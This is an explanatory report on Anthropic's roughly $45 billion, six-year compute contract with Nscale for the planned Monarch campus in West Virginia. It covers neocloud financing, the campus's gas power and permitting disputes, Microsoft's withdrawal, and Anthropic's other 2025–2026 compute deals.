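# Anthropic's $45 billion compute deal with Nscale

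## The companies and the kind of contract they signed

In August 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of computing capacity for six years from Nscale, a London company that builds and runs data centres. The computers will be in a building that Nscale has not yet built on its Monarch campus in West Virginia. The first chips are due in late 2027, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Anthropic will pay up to $44.6 billion, which most news reports round to $45 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, takes the exact figure from Nscale's share prospectus.

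### Why Anthropic rents

Former OpenAI executives, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 (w.media, *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale*, 2026). The company trains AI models and sells access to them. Both run on GPUs, chips made mostly by Nvidia that do many simple calculations at once, and Anthropic needs hundreds of thousands of them.

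If Anthropic bought the chips and built the data centres itself, it would need most of the money before any chips were running. Planning documents put the cost of the full Monarch campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, TNW reports. Anthropic is taking roughly a third of the campus, so by simple proportion the same capacity would cost it something like $24 billion to build. Renting spreads the cost over the years of use and leaves Nscale to raise the construction money.

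In return, the renter must pay enough to cover the landlord's borrowing costs and profit, and must keep paying for years whatever happens to its own sales. Anthropic has committed to long computing contracts while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has not settled on renting permanently, since its prospectus sets out plans for its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

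Companies that rent out computing on this scale fall into two groups. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell storage, databases and office software. Neoclouds mainly rent out big clusters of AI chips. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reports that Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy up to 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. Nscale is a neocloud too, although it calls itself a "hyperscaler" in its press releases.

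### Nscale's origins, owners and board

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, and took its present name in May 2024. Its founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to TNW's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. CoreWeave took a similar route into AI. It started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined Ethereum and rented out its spare GPUs, according to TNW's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*. Mining and AI computing both depend on finding cheap electricity and keeping rows of hot chips running, so the skills carry over, though serving AI customers is much more demanding than mining.

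Nscale raised $155 million in December 2024, $1.1 billion in September 2025 and another $433 million the following month, according to *Nscale*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. In March 2026 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $14.6 billion.

Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment group, led Nscale's September 2025 funding round. It put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In March 2026 it added $350 million in cash and gave Nscale its half of their joint venture in Norway. Aker (2026) then put its stake at about 23.9%, counting all the shares Nscale might still have to issue. It expected the stake to fall to 22.7% once Nscale had paid, partly in shares, for the company with rights to the Monarch land. Aker is listed on the Oslo stock exchange and issues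 notices there about large events at Nscale. In an August 2026 notice, it confirmed a contract worth about $45 billion at Monarch but didn't name the customer. Neither Nscale nor Anthropic had formally announced the deal at the time, w.media noted.

The other backer is Nvidia, which joined all three of the latest rounds. Its shares carry no votes, and according to Rijo, it will be the only holder of non-voting shares after a stock market listing. Nscale spends most of its money on Nvidia chips, including those Anthropic is renting. Nvidia has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which gives it a financial interest in both sides of the deal. Axios wrote of Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia that circular arrangements of this sort had drawn skepticism.

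Nscale announced three new directors at the time of the March funding: Sheryl Sandberg, former chief operating officer of Meta; Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran Meta's global affairs; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo (Nscale, 2026). They joined Payne, Aker's chief executive Øyvind Eriksen and two others.

In September 2026, Nscale was running only about 25,000 GPUs at five sites, four of them in buildings it shared with other organisations, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Sacra says Nscale builds its own data centres "rather than leasing capacity", but the same profile mentions a Texas site that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital. Monarch, with its own power plant, is a far bigger construction job than anything Nscale has finished.

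### Why the unit is the megawatt

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a data centre's capacity in megawatts is the power it can supply to its equipment. About 345,000 American homes use 460 megawatts at any one time, according to a Bloomberg estimate reported by TNW.

Computing capacity is measured in electricity partly because electricity is often in short supply. When Nscale announced its plans for Monarch, it said that estimates showed supply was limited by how quickly power and new capacity come online. (Nscale has an interest in saying so, since it is selling a site with its own power.) Megawatts are also a more stable measure than the number of chips, because a building's wiring and cooling fix its megawatts for years, while the number of chips it can hold changes with each new generation of hardware.

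Power capacity is easy to convert into a number of GPUs when the chip is known. Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) describes an earlier plan for Monarch that paired 1.35 gigawatts with about 430,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the same generation meant for Anthropic. That is a little over 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of anything else the capacity figure covers. At the same ratio, 460 megawatts would run nearly 150,000 GPUs, about six times as many as Nscale had working when it signed the deal. The true number could differ if the design has changed.

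Megawatts are a poor guide to how much computing a customer gets, because a data hall with newer chips can do much more work than one with older chips and the same power supply. A price per megawatt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which chips are installed.

### Three things called a "compute deal"

News reports use "compute deal" for at least three kinds of purchase. A customer can rent a powered building and fill it with its own chips. It can lease chips from their owner and find somewhere to put them. Or it can buy a full computing service, in which one supplier provides the building, power and chips and keeps them running.

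| Contract | The seller provides | The customer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a powered building | Building, electricity, cooling | Chips, network, technicians, software |
| Leasing chips | Chips | Building, electricity, technicians, software |
| Buying a computing service | Building, electricity, cooling, chips, network, upkeep | Its own programs and data |

The entry for Nscale's trade mark in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) separately lists the rental of data centre facilities, the rental of computer hardware and the supply of GPUs as a cloud service.

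The differences between these contracts matter most when comparing prices. Chips account for about two thirds of the cost of a site like Monarch, so a contract that includes them should cost several times as much per megawatt as one for a building alone. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. TNW, for instance, mentions the Nscale agreement alongside a $50 billion deal between Anthropic and a company called Fluidstack. Techzine's *Anthropic leases data center capacity from CoreWeave* describes that $50 billion as a commitment to new data centres, whereas the Nscale agreement is for six years' use of another company's machines.

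Anthropic's contract with Nscale is for a full computing service, not just data center space. Aker (2026) said in its stock exchange notice on the day the news broke that Nscale would "provide AI compute capacity". EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) says the agreements cover GPU capacity and that Nscale earns revenue from its contracts only after it has acquired the equipment, installed it and put it into service.

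How much software comes with the machines is less certain. Nscale's range runs from a service that charges by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, to "bare-metal" clusters, which come without preinstalled software. Bare-metal clusters suit customers with more advanced requirements, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic fits that description, so bare metal seems more likely. Either way, Nscale buys the chips and bears the risk that they won't be running on time.

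### How a neocloud makes its money

A neocloud starts by signing a customer. In an invented example, a customer agrees to pay $100 million a year for five years to use a 10-megawatt hall full of chips. The hall and chips will cost $350 million, which the neocloud does not have.

So the neocloud borrows. The lender cares less about the neocloud's finances than about the customer's promise to pay, and it takes the chips as security in case the customer doesn't pay. It might lend $280 million at about 8% interest, with the neocloud's shareholders putting up the other $70 million. Nscale has taken loans of this general kind. In February 2026, it announced a $1.4 billion loan secured on GPUs for clusters in four European countries (Nscale, 2026). This was a "delayed draw" loan, which the borrower takes in stages as it needs the money. At the end of August, Nscale closed about $3 billion of secured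 loan commitments for GPU installations in Texas and North Carolina, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

With the money in place, the neocloud orders the chips, builds or leases a hall, and installs and tests the machines. The customer starts paying once the machines work. Of the $100 million in annual revenue, perhaps $15 million goes to electricity and staff and $70 million to the lender, which leaves $15 million. Over five years that comes to $75 million, barely more than the shareholders put in, so any substantial profit depends on what the hall and the ageing chips can still earn after the contract ends.

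If the hall in the example opens a year late, interest alone costs about $22 million, more than a year's surplus, and the customer may also be owed compensation. By October 2026, Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord in Norway was six months behind schedule, which EconoTimes attributes to leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction.

These deals are also hard to sequence because each party wants another to move first. Lenders want a signed customer, customers want a builder who already has the money, and the chip supplier wants to be paid. A neocloud can therefore have a very large signed contract but lack the means to fulfill it.

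### Four terms that measure a promise

In a letter of intent, two parties state that they plan to make a contract, usually without binding themselves to do so. If the customer in the example had signed only a letter of intent for its $500 million of computing and changed its mind a month later, it would normally owe nothing. Microsoft signed such a letter for Monarch in March 2026 and withdrew that summer. By contrast, Aker (2025) described Microsoft's September 2025 agreement for computing at Narvik, Norway, as a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion.

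Contracted value is the total a customer would pay over the life of a contract if the supplier delivered everything. In the example, the neocloud can report $500 million of contracted value as soon as the customer signs a binding contract, even if it has no data hall, chips or revenue yet. The $44.6 billion in Anthropic's agreement is also contracted value, and the words "up to" before it mean that it is a maximum.

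In Nscale's filings, a contract is active once service has begun. If the same neocloud also had an older $50 million contract and was already serving that customer, it would report $550 million in total, of which $50 million would be active. At the end of August 2026, Nscale's active share was even smaller, at $2.6 billion of $103.4 billion.

A take-or-pay term requires the customer to pay for delivered capacity even if it goes unused. If the customer in the example needs only 6 of its 10 megawatts one year, it still owes the full $100 million, rather than the $60 million it would owe under a contract that charged by use. Lenders like the term, and Sacra credits a $6.3 billion agreement of this type with protecting CoreWeave against a fall in demand. The term doesn't protect a supplier that fails to deliver. Nscale's customer contracts set deadlines and penalties for missing them, according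 to EconoTimes, so the company has to finish its buildings before it can benefit from a customer's duty to pay.

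## March to summer 2026: the West Virginia site and Microsoft's withdrawal

The building that Nscale has to finish for Anthropic will stand in Mason County, West Virginia, a few miles north of Point Pleasant. The Ohio River separates the county from Ohio to the west. Nscale puts the size of its Monarch Compute Campus at up to 2,250 acres, but the air permit application for the first phase covers roughly 1,100, according to Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, an analysis of the project from before Microsoft's exit became public. One of the three data centre buildings will cover the runway of a former county airport.

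### From hydrogen plant to data centre

Fidelis New Energy, a Texas company, had been planning a project on this land since 2021, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. The project began as the Mountaineer GigaSystem, a plant that would make hydrogen from natural gas and pump the carbon dioxide underground. Fidelis meant to sell the hydrogen as a clean fuel to chemical makers, transport companies, utilities and data centres. In August 2023, the state's Economic Development Authority approved up to $62.5 million in forgivable loans for the plant, according to Adams's *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands*. The state would forgive the first $25 million if Fidelis got its permits and drilled its storage wells on time, and the other $37.5 million if the company kept its promises on jobs and investment.

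By early 2026 Fidelis had turned to data centres. In January it launched American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp) with the investment firm 8090 Industries to own and run the campus. According to Measured AI, Amazon, Meta and Fluidstack had reportedly looked at the site by then, but none took it.

In mid-March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy AIPCorp, including its land, permits and power agreements. Nscale (2026) said the staff of AIPCorp and Fidelis would move to a new energy division in Houston, led by AIPCorp's chief executive, Daniel Shapiro. The Information noted that 8090 Industries, an investor on the selling side, had also invested in Nscale.

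### What West Virginia allows a microgrid to do

A microgrid is a local electricity network that has its own generators and can run separately from the public grid. It appeals to data centre developers mainly because it lets them avoid the wait for a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid in West Virginia and many neighbouring states, has a queue of more than six years for new connections, according to Latitude Media's *Microsoft is embracing off-grid gas for West Virginia data centers*.

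West Virginia created a legal status for such networks in 2025 with House Bill 2014. The law lets the state's Secretary of Commerce certify a "microgrid district" of up to 2,250 acres, the same figure that Nscale gives for Monarch. A company that generates power inside the district doesn't need a siting certificate from the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, and the commission can't regulate its prices or conditions of service. The company also doesn't have to connect to a public utility.

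In return, the law sets limits, which the West Virginia Department of Commerce lists in its *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program*. More than 70% of the electricity must go to large data centres within the district, and no more than 10% may go to the wholesale market. The generator and its customers in the district must pay for all the plant and wiring. Nscale's promise that Monarch won't raise other people's electricity bills depends partly on that rule.

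The hydrogen project already had a microgrid designation, and a 2025 law, House Bill 2014, widened it to cover more kinds of generation, CommercialSearch reports. The law also dropped an earlier requirement that microgrids use renewable energy, so a developer could plan to run a whole campus on gas. The data centre needed a separate certificate, which the state announced only in early September 2026, after Anthropic had signed (Coyne, 2026, *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va*).

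Counties and towns have almost no power over a certified project and cannot enforce zoning rules or noise limits against it. Developers may also black out "confidential business information" in public documents, which Latitude Media notes could include emissions, noise levels and water use. Chris Morris, who directs the state's Data Economy Office, argued in West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As data centers eye W.Va., local communities feel overlooked* that the state needs one predictable set of rules to compete for investment. Since then, legislators have approved rules that require applicants to describe the likely effects on nearby homes, schools and historic sites and how they would offset them.

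Monarch gets no general exemption from property tax, and Nscale will pay at the same rate as other businesses. However, the law divides additional revenue unusually. Half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax, 30% to the host county and 10% to all the state's counties by population, while two smaller state funds share the rest. This division can't cover every tax, because Nscale projects more than $80 million a year in new revenue and says $40 million of it would go to Mason County's schools. The projection depends on the campus opening as planned.

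### How Nscale plans to power the campus

Nscale's subsidiary Monarch Cloud Campus applied for an air permit on 20 April 2026. The application describes 864 gas-fired piston engines, each driving a 2.5-megawatt generator, for a total of 2.16 gigawatts (Ross, 2026, *3 buildings, nearly 1,000 natural gas, diesel engines*). Caterpillar is to supply the engines. Each of the three buildings is H-shaped, with four wings, and each wing has its own block of 72 engines. Diesel engines provide emergency power.

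One building therefore has 288 engines, which can produce 720 megawatts. Measured AI puts the building's peak demand at about 600 megawatts, so a sixth of the engines could be offline without a shortage.

Both figures are well above the roughly 450 megawatts of computing capacity that Nscale has for sale in each building, probably because that capacity covers little besides the computers. The 430,000 GPUs planned for the campus would fill just under 6,000 NVL72 racks, and 1.35 gigawatts spread across them comes to about 226 kilowatts per rack. A rack alone uses 180 to 220 kilowatts, according to Measured AI, so most of the power for cooling must come from outside the capacity on sale.

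Piston engines suit this work because they start quickly. Caterpillar says these can go from zero to full power in about seven seconds. That is still too slow for AI training, in which thousands of GPUs start and pause their calculations together and can change demand by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Nscale plans to install batteries alongside the engines. The batteries will charge when demand dips and discharge when it peaks, to keep the load on the engines steadier.

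The gas will come through the Prosperity Line, a 30-mile pipeline that the utility Hope Gas is building for $250 million. Stuart Pann, an adviser to Nscale, told Latitude Media that four separate pipelines could eventually supply the site.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Hope Gas completes the main pipeline |
| September 2026 to August 2027 | Caterpillar delivers the engines |
| Late 2027 | First computing begins |
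| First half of 2028 | Power plant reaches 2 gigawatts |
| 2031 | Power plant reaches about 8 gigawatts |

Under this timetable, computing begins several months before the power plant is complete, which is feasible because the first building needs only a third of the engines. If Caterpillar delivered them at an even pace, the first 288 would be on site by about the end of 2026, leaving most of a year to install and test them. But Nscale also needs the gas, the air permit, the building and the chips, and a problem with any of them would delay the start. Nscale has kept the late-2027 date since March, despite changing customers.

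The 8-gigawatt figure is much more speculative. Reaching it would take about 3,200 engines of the planned size, and the air permit application covers only the first 864. The whole state has about 16 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to figures Governor Patrick Morrisey uses for his energy programme.

Nscale's promise to store carbon underground is also vague. In its announcement of the Microsoft letter, Nscale (2026) said it was "pursuing carbon sequestration to offset emissions". Pann was more cautious, telling Latitude Media that Nscale was exploring the technology, that it would need its own pipelines, and that the decision would depend on customer demand and cost. He also said there were no plans for clean energy at the site. Measured AI found no tonnage, date or operator attached to the storage plan, and reported that the engines could emit up to 11 million tons of carbon dioxide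 equivalent a year. Carbon storage had been central to the hydrogen project, and the state's loan terms required progress on it, so the promise has weakened as the site's purpose has changed.

Accounts of the power supply differ. Coyne describes a wood-chip-burning plant with carbon capture as a possible source of electricity for Monarch. In November 2025 the state did approve an air permit for a biomass plant linked to the data centre, according to *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition* (Tony, 2025). But in Nscale's own application, the campus's main power supply is gas.

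### Permits, flooding and the neighbours

Residents began to organise almost as soon as Nscale announced the purchase. More than 60 people came to a meeting in Point Pleasant on 17 March, two days after the deadline for comments on the site's stormwater permit. Douglas (2026) reported that the local newspaper had printed the correct date, but the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) had emailed a later one. By the time residents learned of the mistake, the department had issued the permit. It then agreed to review comments that arrived by 25 March, according to WV Citizen Action Group's *After Clerical Error, DEP Agrees to Later Deadline for Comments* (2026).

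Stormwater soon became the neighbours' most specific complaint, after heavy rain in May sent water from the construction site into nearby homes. WV MetroNews (2026) reported that the site manager, Jason Bechtle, replied that inspectors had found the stormwater controls in compliance the week before and that the company would pay for cleanup and repairs.

It happened again on 11 July. WVDEP (2026) found that rain had overwhelmed the controls and carried sediment into neighbouring properties, and that work in another part of the site had begun before the company installed the required sediment controls there. The department ordered the company to stop moving earth in that area until it had installed them, and to repair and strengthen the controls that had failed. The company again said it would clean up and repair the homes at no cost to the residents. The order didn't halt the whole project,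 but the July failure weakens Bechtle's defence in May, because a site can pass an inspection and still flood neighbouring properties in the next storm.

Neighbours have also complained of dust, and a state inspector recorded "large dust clouds" on 5 May. Nscale officials say earth banks, trees and equipment inside the buildings will shield nearby houses from noise. The company also says it will cool the computers in closed loops and use none of the county's drinking water. It could still use water from other sources, and Fidelis had advertised the site's access to industrial water.

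Air pollution is a bigger question for the permit. The department's preliminary review found that the power plant could meet the air-quality rules. It also classed the plant as a major source of hazardous pollutants, with the potential to emit about 619 short tons a year, including 299 of formaldehyde (Meadows, 2026, *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*). These figures already account for filters and catalysts that, according to the application, remove 95% of the formaldehyde from the engines' exhaust.

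In November 2026 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ranked Monarch among the country's largest potential data centre polluters. Meadows, a commentator who broadly favours the project, objects that the ranking uses maximum emissions for a plant that does not exist yet. The objection is fair, but actual emissions may not be much lower. The maximum is based on the engines running almost every hour of the year, and data centres also run day and night. If emissions were proportional to output, a campus at peak demand all year would produce about five sixths of the maximum.

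Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied that existing power plants emit similar amounts, and in some cases more. Morgan King of the WV Citizen Action Group argues that people around Point Pleasant already live with pollution from power plants on both sides of the river and that Monarch would add to it.

At the start of December, WVDEP had still published only a preliminary finding, and its list of open cases, *NSR Permit Applications*, includes Monarch. Nscale's stormwater permit allows it to prepare the ground, but it needs the air permit for the engines.

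### Microsoft's letter of intent

When Nscale announced the purchase of the site, it also named Microsoft as its first prospective tenant. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts of computing, the entire first phase. Nscale would fill all three buildings with Vera Rubin GPUs and deliver them in stages from late 2027.

Under the plan, Microsoft would buy a computing service for an initial period of several years, and there would also be a long-term lease on the data centre. Nscale did not publish the contracts' lengths or prices. A lease that outlasted the computing service would have kept some rent coming in.

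The $71 billion in the planning documents is for the same three buildings, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). Without the $47 billion for chips, about $24 billion remains, which fits Nscale's figure of "more than $20 billion" for the campus and its power plant. The chip figure, around $109,000 per GPU, is harder to check. Measured AI used recent prices for complete racks to estimate that servers cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, which would come to nearly $68 billion for the whole campus. The two estimates may count different equipment, but the gap is large enough that the final cost could be well above $71 billion.

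Construction would employ 4,375 people, Channel Insider reports, and the finished campus would have 645 permanent jobs on site.

Nscale was raising money at the time. According to The Information, its fundraising documents, prepared by Goldman Sachs, projected that revenue would rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027, assuming that the AIPCorp purchase went through. Monarch could have supplied little of the 2027 revenue, because its first computers were not due until late that year. Even at the price Anthropic later accepted, the three buildings together would bring in about $22 billion a year.

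Measured AI describes the letter of intent as non-binding, so Microsoft had no duty to sign a full contract, rent the capacity or pay for any of the construction. Letters of intent sometimes include a few binding terms, such as confidentiality or a period of exclusive talks, but Nscale's announcement mentioned none. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, called the collaboration "an important step" in the same announcement, but this did not commit Microsoft to anything.

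Nscale had already agreed to buy the site and taken over the arrangement for 2 gigawatts of Caterpillar engines, and earthmoving was under way by the spring. If Microsoft left, Nscale would lose a customer with ample means to pay but would still have the land, the engine order and the bills.

### Why Microsoft left, and Google passed

Microsoft withdrew during the summer. The fullest account is Capelouto (2026), *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, a report for the news site Semafor that relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. That person said Microsoft left during a review of its data centre portfolio and of its share of on-site power generation. Microsoft declined to comment. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft had dropped the letter, so the withdrawal is better supported than the explanation for it.

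The mention of on-site power may point to a reason for Microsoft's withdrawal. Olivia Wang, an analyst at the research firm Sightline, told Latitude Media that Monarch would have been Microsoft's first fully off-grid, gas-powered data centre at the gigawatt scale. Microsoft has pledged to remove more carbon from the air than it emits. Measured AI calculated that Monarch's maximum emissions were about 77 times Microsoft's direct emissions in its 2024 financial year, although Microsoft would have had to count them as a supplier's emissions, not its own.

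A climate motive is only a guess. In the spring Microsoft confirmed it was in talks over power from a proposed gas plant in Texas, so it had no general objection to gas. Its worry about on-site generation could equally have been about cost or reliability. Capelouto's source mentioned neither the pending air permit nor the July flooding.

Google had talked to Nscale about the same campus, but Capelouto's source said those talks failed for reasons connected with an internal review of Google's computing needs and capital spending. Google didn't respond to Semafor's request for comment. Its finances make the explanation plausible. In July its parent, Alphabet, raised its 2026 spending forecast and reported spending more cash in the quarter than it brought in. Executives also said they gave priority to developing the most advanced AI models when allocating computing power. Google does that work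 on its own custom hardware, while Monarch is designed around Nvidia's.

Capelouto presents the interest from Google and Microsoft as a sign of how fiercely AI companies are competing for capacity. Having other companies to talk to was certainly useful to Nscale, and Anthropic agreed before the end of the summer to take the first building. But two of the world's largest buyers of computing had looked closely at Monarch and turned it down. Nscale also still needed customers for the other two buildings, which Microsoft would have filled.

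After leaving Monarch, Microsoft still had separate contracts with Nscale, which Measured AI had valued at around $46 billion before the exit. According to Parameter, Microsoft had expanded its order at Narvik, Norway, to include more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs after OpenAI dropped out of talks for capacity there.

On 19 October Microsoft confirmed that it had also pulled out of a planned Nscale data centre in Britain (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). The site, at Loughton on the edge of London, reportedly can't get a grid connection before the 2030s. Microsoft said the decision concerned a single site and that it remained "committed to the partnership with Nscale" (Williams, *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*, 2026). Nscale said it still wanted to build at Loughton and would look for other sources of energy.

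## Late 2025 to August 2026: why Anthropic was buying so much capacity

Anthropic was less able than Microsoft and Google to turn Monarch down, because its sales in the first half of 2026 grew faster than its supply of computers.

### Sales that outran the computers

Anthropic describes its growth using run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the company's announced figures up to April 2026. The May figure comes from Particle News, and the September figure comes from Parekh (2026), a newsletter article in *AI* that compares Anthropic's computing deals with OpenAI's.

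| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1 billion |
| Early September 2025 | Over $5 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion |
| Early September 2026 | Over $65 billion |

Revenue more than doubled in the eight weeks to 6 April. Over roughly the same period, the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from just over 500 to more than 1,000, according to Anthropic (2026). Much of the new demand was for the coding tool Claude Code and for Cowork, a similar product for office work. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the demand surprised the company.

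An AI company has to run its chips for every answer, so a rush of new customers adds more to its costs than it would for most software companies. A coding tool that works on a task for an hour also uses far more computing than a short chat. New data centres take a year or more to build, so Anthropic was serving its 2026 customers largely with capacity it had arranged when it was much smaller. As late as December 2025, it told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, Parekh writes. Its run-rate revenue was then about a seventh of what it would be the following September.

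In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that growth at this pace put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. The rush of consumers in particular had made Claude slower and less reliable for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

Anthropic also rationed its existing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" and a shift towards charging customers by use. Anthropic limited how much Claude Code subscribers could use in any five-hour period, and lowered the limit for Pro and Max subscribers at busy times. On 6 May it doubled the five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour reduction and let developers send more requests to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to its new computing deals. Anthropic eased the limits on the day it announced more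 supply, which is good evidence that it had imposed them because it was short of computers rather than because it wanted to charge more.

In April, OpenAI said that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing capacity, according to GeekWire. OpenAI had a competitive interest in saying this, but Anthropic conceded part of the point in its own announcement a week later. OpenAI was short of capacity too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that summer that the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train and which products to expand, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

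### The agreements, in order

The table lists Anthropic's main agreements by the date of the announcement or first news report. "Not announced" means the companies gave no figure at the time.

| Date | Supplier | Sum | Length | Capacity | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion | Not announced | Up to 1 GW | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
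| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Not announced | Not announced | 5 GW | Google TPU |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Over $100 billion | 10 years | Up to 5 GW | Amazon Trainium2 to Trainium4 |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Over 300 MW at the first site | Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 at the first site |
| 22 July 2026 | AMD | Not announced | Not announced | Up to 2 GW | AMD MI450 series |
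| 4 August 2026 | Volta | $10 billion | 6 years | 133 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| 10 August 2026 | Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion | 20 years | 191 MW | None (building only) |
| 26 August 2026 | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 6 years | About 460 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| 31 August 2026 | Lambda | $35 billion | 6 years | About 350 MW | Nvidia |

Fluidstack, a British cloud company, is building data centres to Anthropic's design. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) calls this the first major construction project that Anthropic took on directly rather than through a cloud partner. Anthropic (2025) said sites in Texas and New York would open during 2026.

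Microsoft said that under their deal, Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure computing and also "contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". Taken literally, the gigawatt is on top of the $30 billion, but Parekh treats it as what the $30 billion buys, which would make Azure look extraordinarily cheap compared with Nscale.

Google was already due to supply about 1 gigawatt in 2026 under an agreement from the previous October. The new agreement adds more capacity from 2027. It covers TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. Broadcom told investors in a filing that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts, which is only part of the total, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic later put the whole agreement at 5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom also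 said in the filing that Anthropic's use of the extra capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance.

Amazon says its agreement covers its own AI chip, Trainium, and large numbers of Graviton general-purpose processors. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. It expected meaningful new capacity within three months and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, so this deal, unlike Google's, could help with the shortage fairly soon. Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and may add up to $20 billion.

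The quickest relief came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the AI model Grok. Within the month, Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. TechInformed lists its chips as H100s, H200s and GB200s, all older than Vera Rubin. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. The fee covers the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and capacity at a second site, Colossus II. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion, almost the same as the Nscale contract.

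AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is supplying racks of chips rather than a computing service. AMD said that installation of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027. The companies had not said which data centres would hold the racks when they announced the deal. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The chips will cost far more than that if Anthropic takes all 2 gigawatts, although Channel Insider calls the agreement a "$5 billion server deal".

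Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, is instead providing a building without the AI chips. It plans to hand over the first half of its Rockdale site in Texas in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028 (Riot Platforms, 2026). Anthropic can extend the 20-year lease twice, for five years each time, which would raise the lease's total value to about $16.1 billion. Anthropic has also leased 401 megawatts in Kentucky from TeraWulf, another former bitcoin miner. On the day of the Riot announcement, Macquarie (2026) said its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, to build data centres and lease them to Anthropic.

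Two of the August deals involve a chain of companies. In Norway, Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, owns the building at Tydal. Volta rents it, fills it with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to Anthropic. Bitdeer (2026) expects a little under $300 million a year in rent, plus the cost of electricity, while Anthropic's payments to Volta average about $1.7 billion a year. Volta needs the difference to pay for the chips. Its lease runs for 16 years, but Anthropic's contract lasts only six, and Volta can't leave without a fee until year ten. If Anthropic doesn't renew, Volta will have to cover at least four years of rent from somewhere else.

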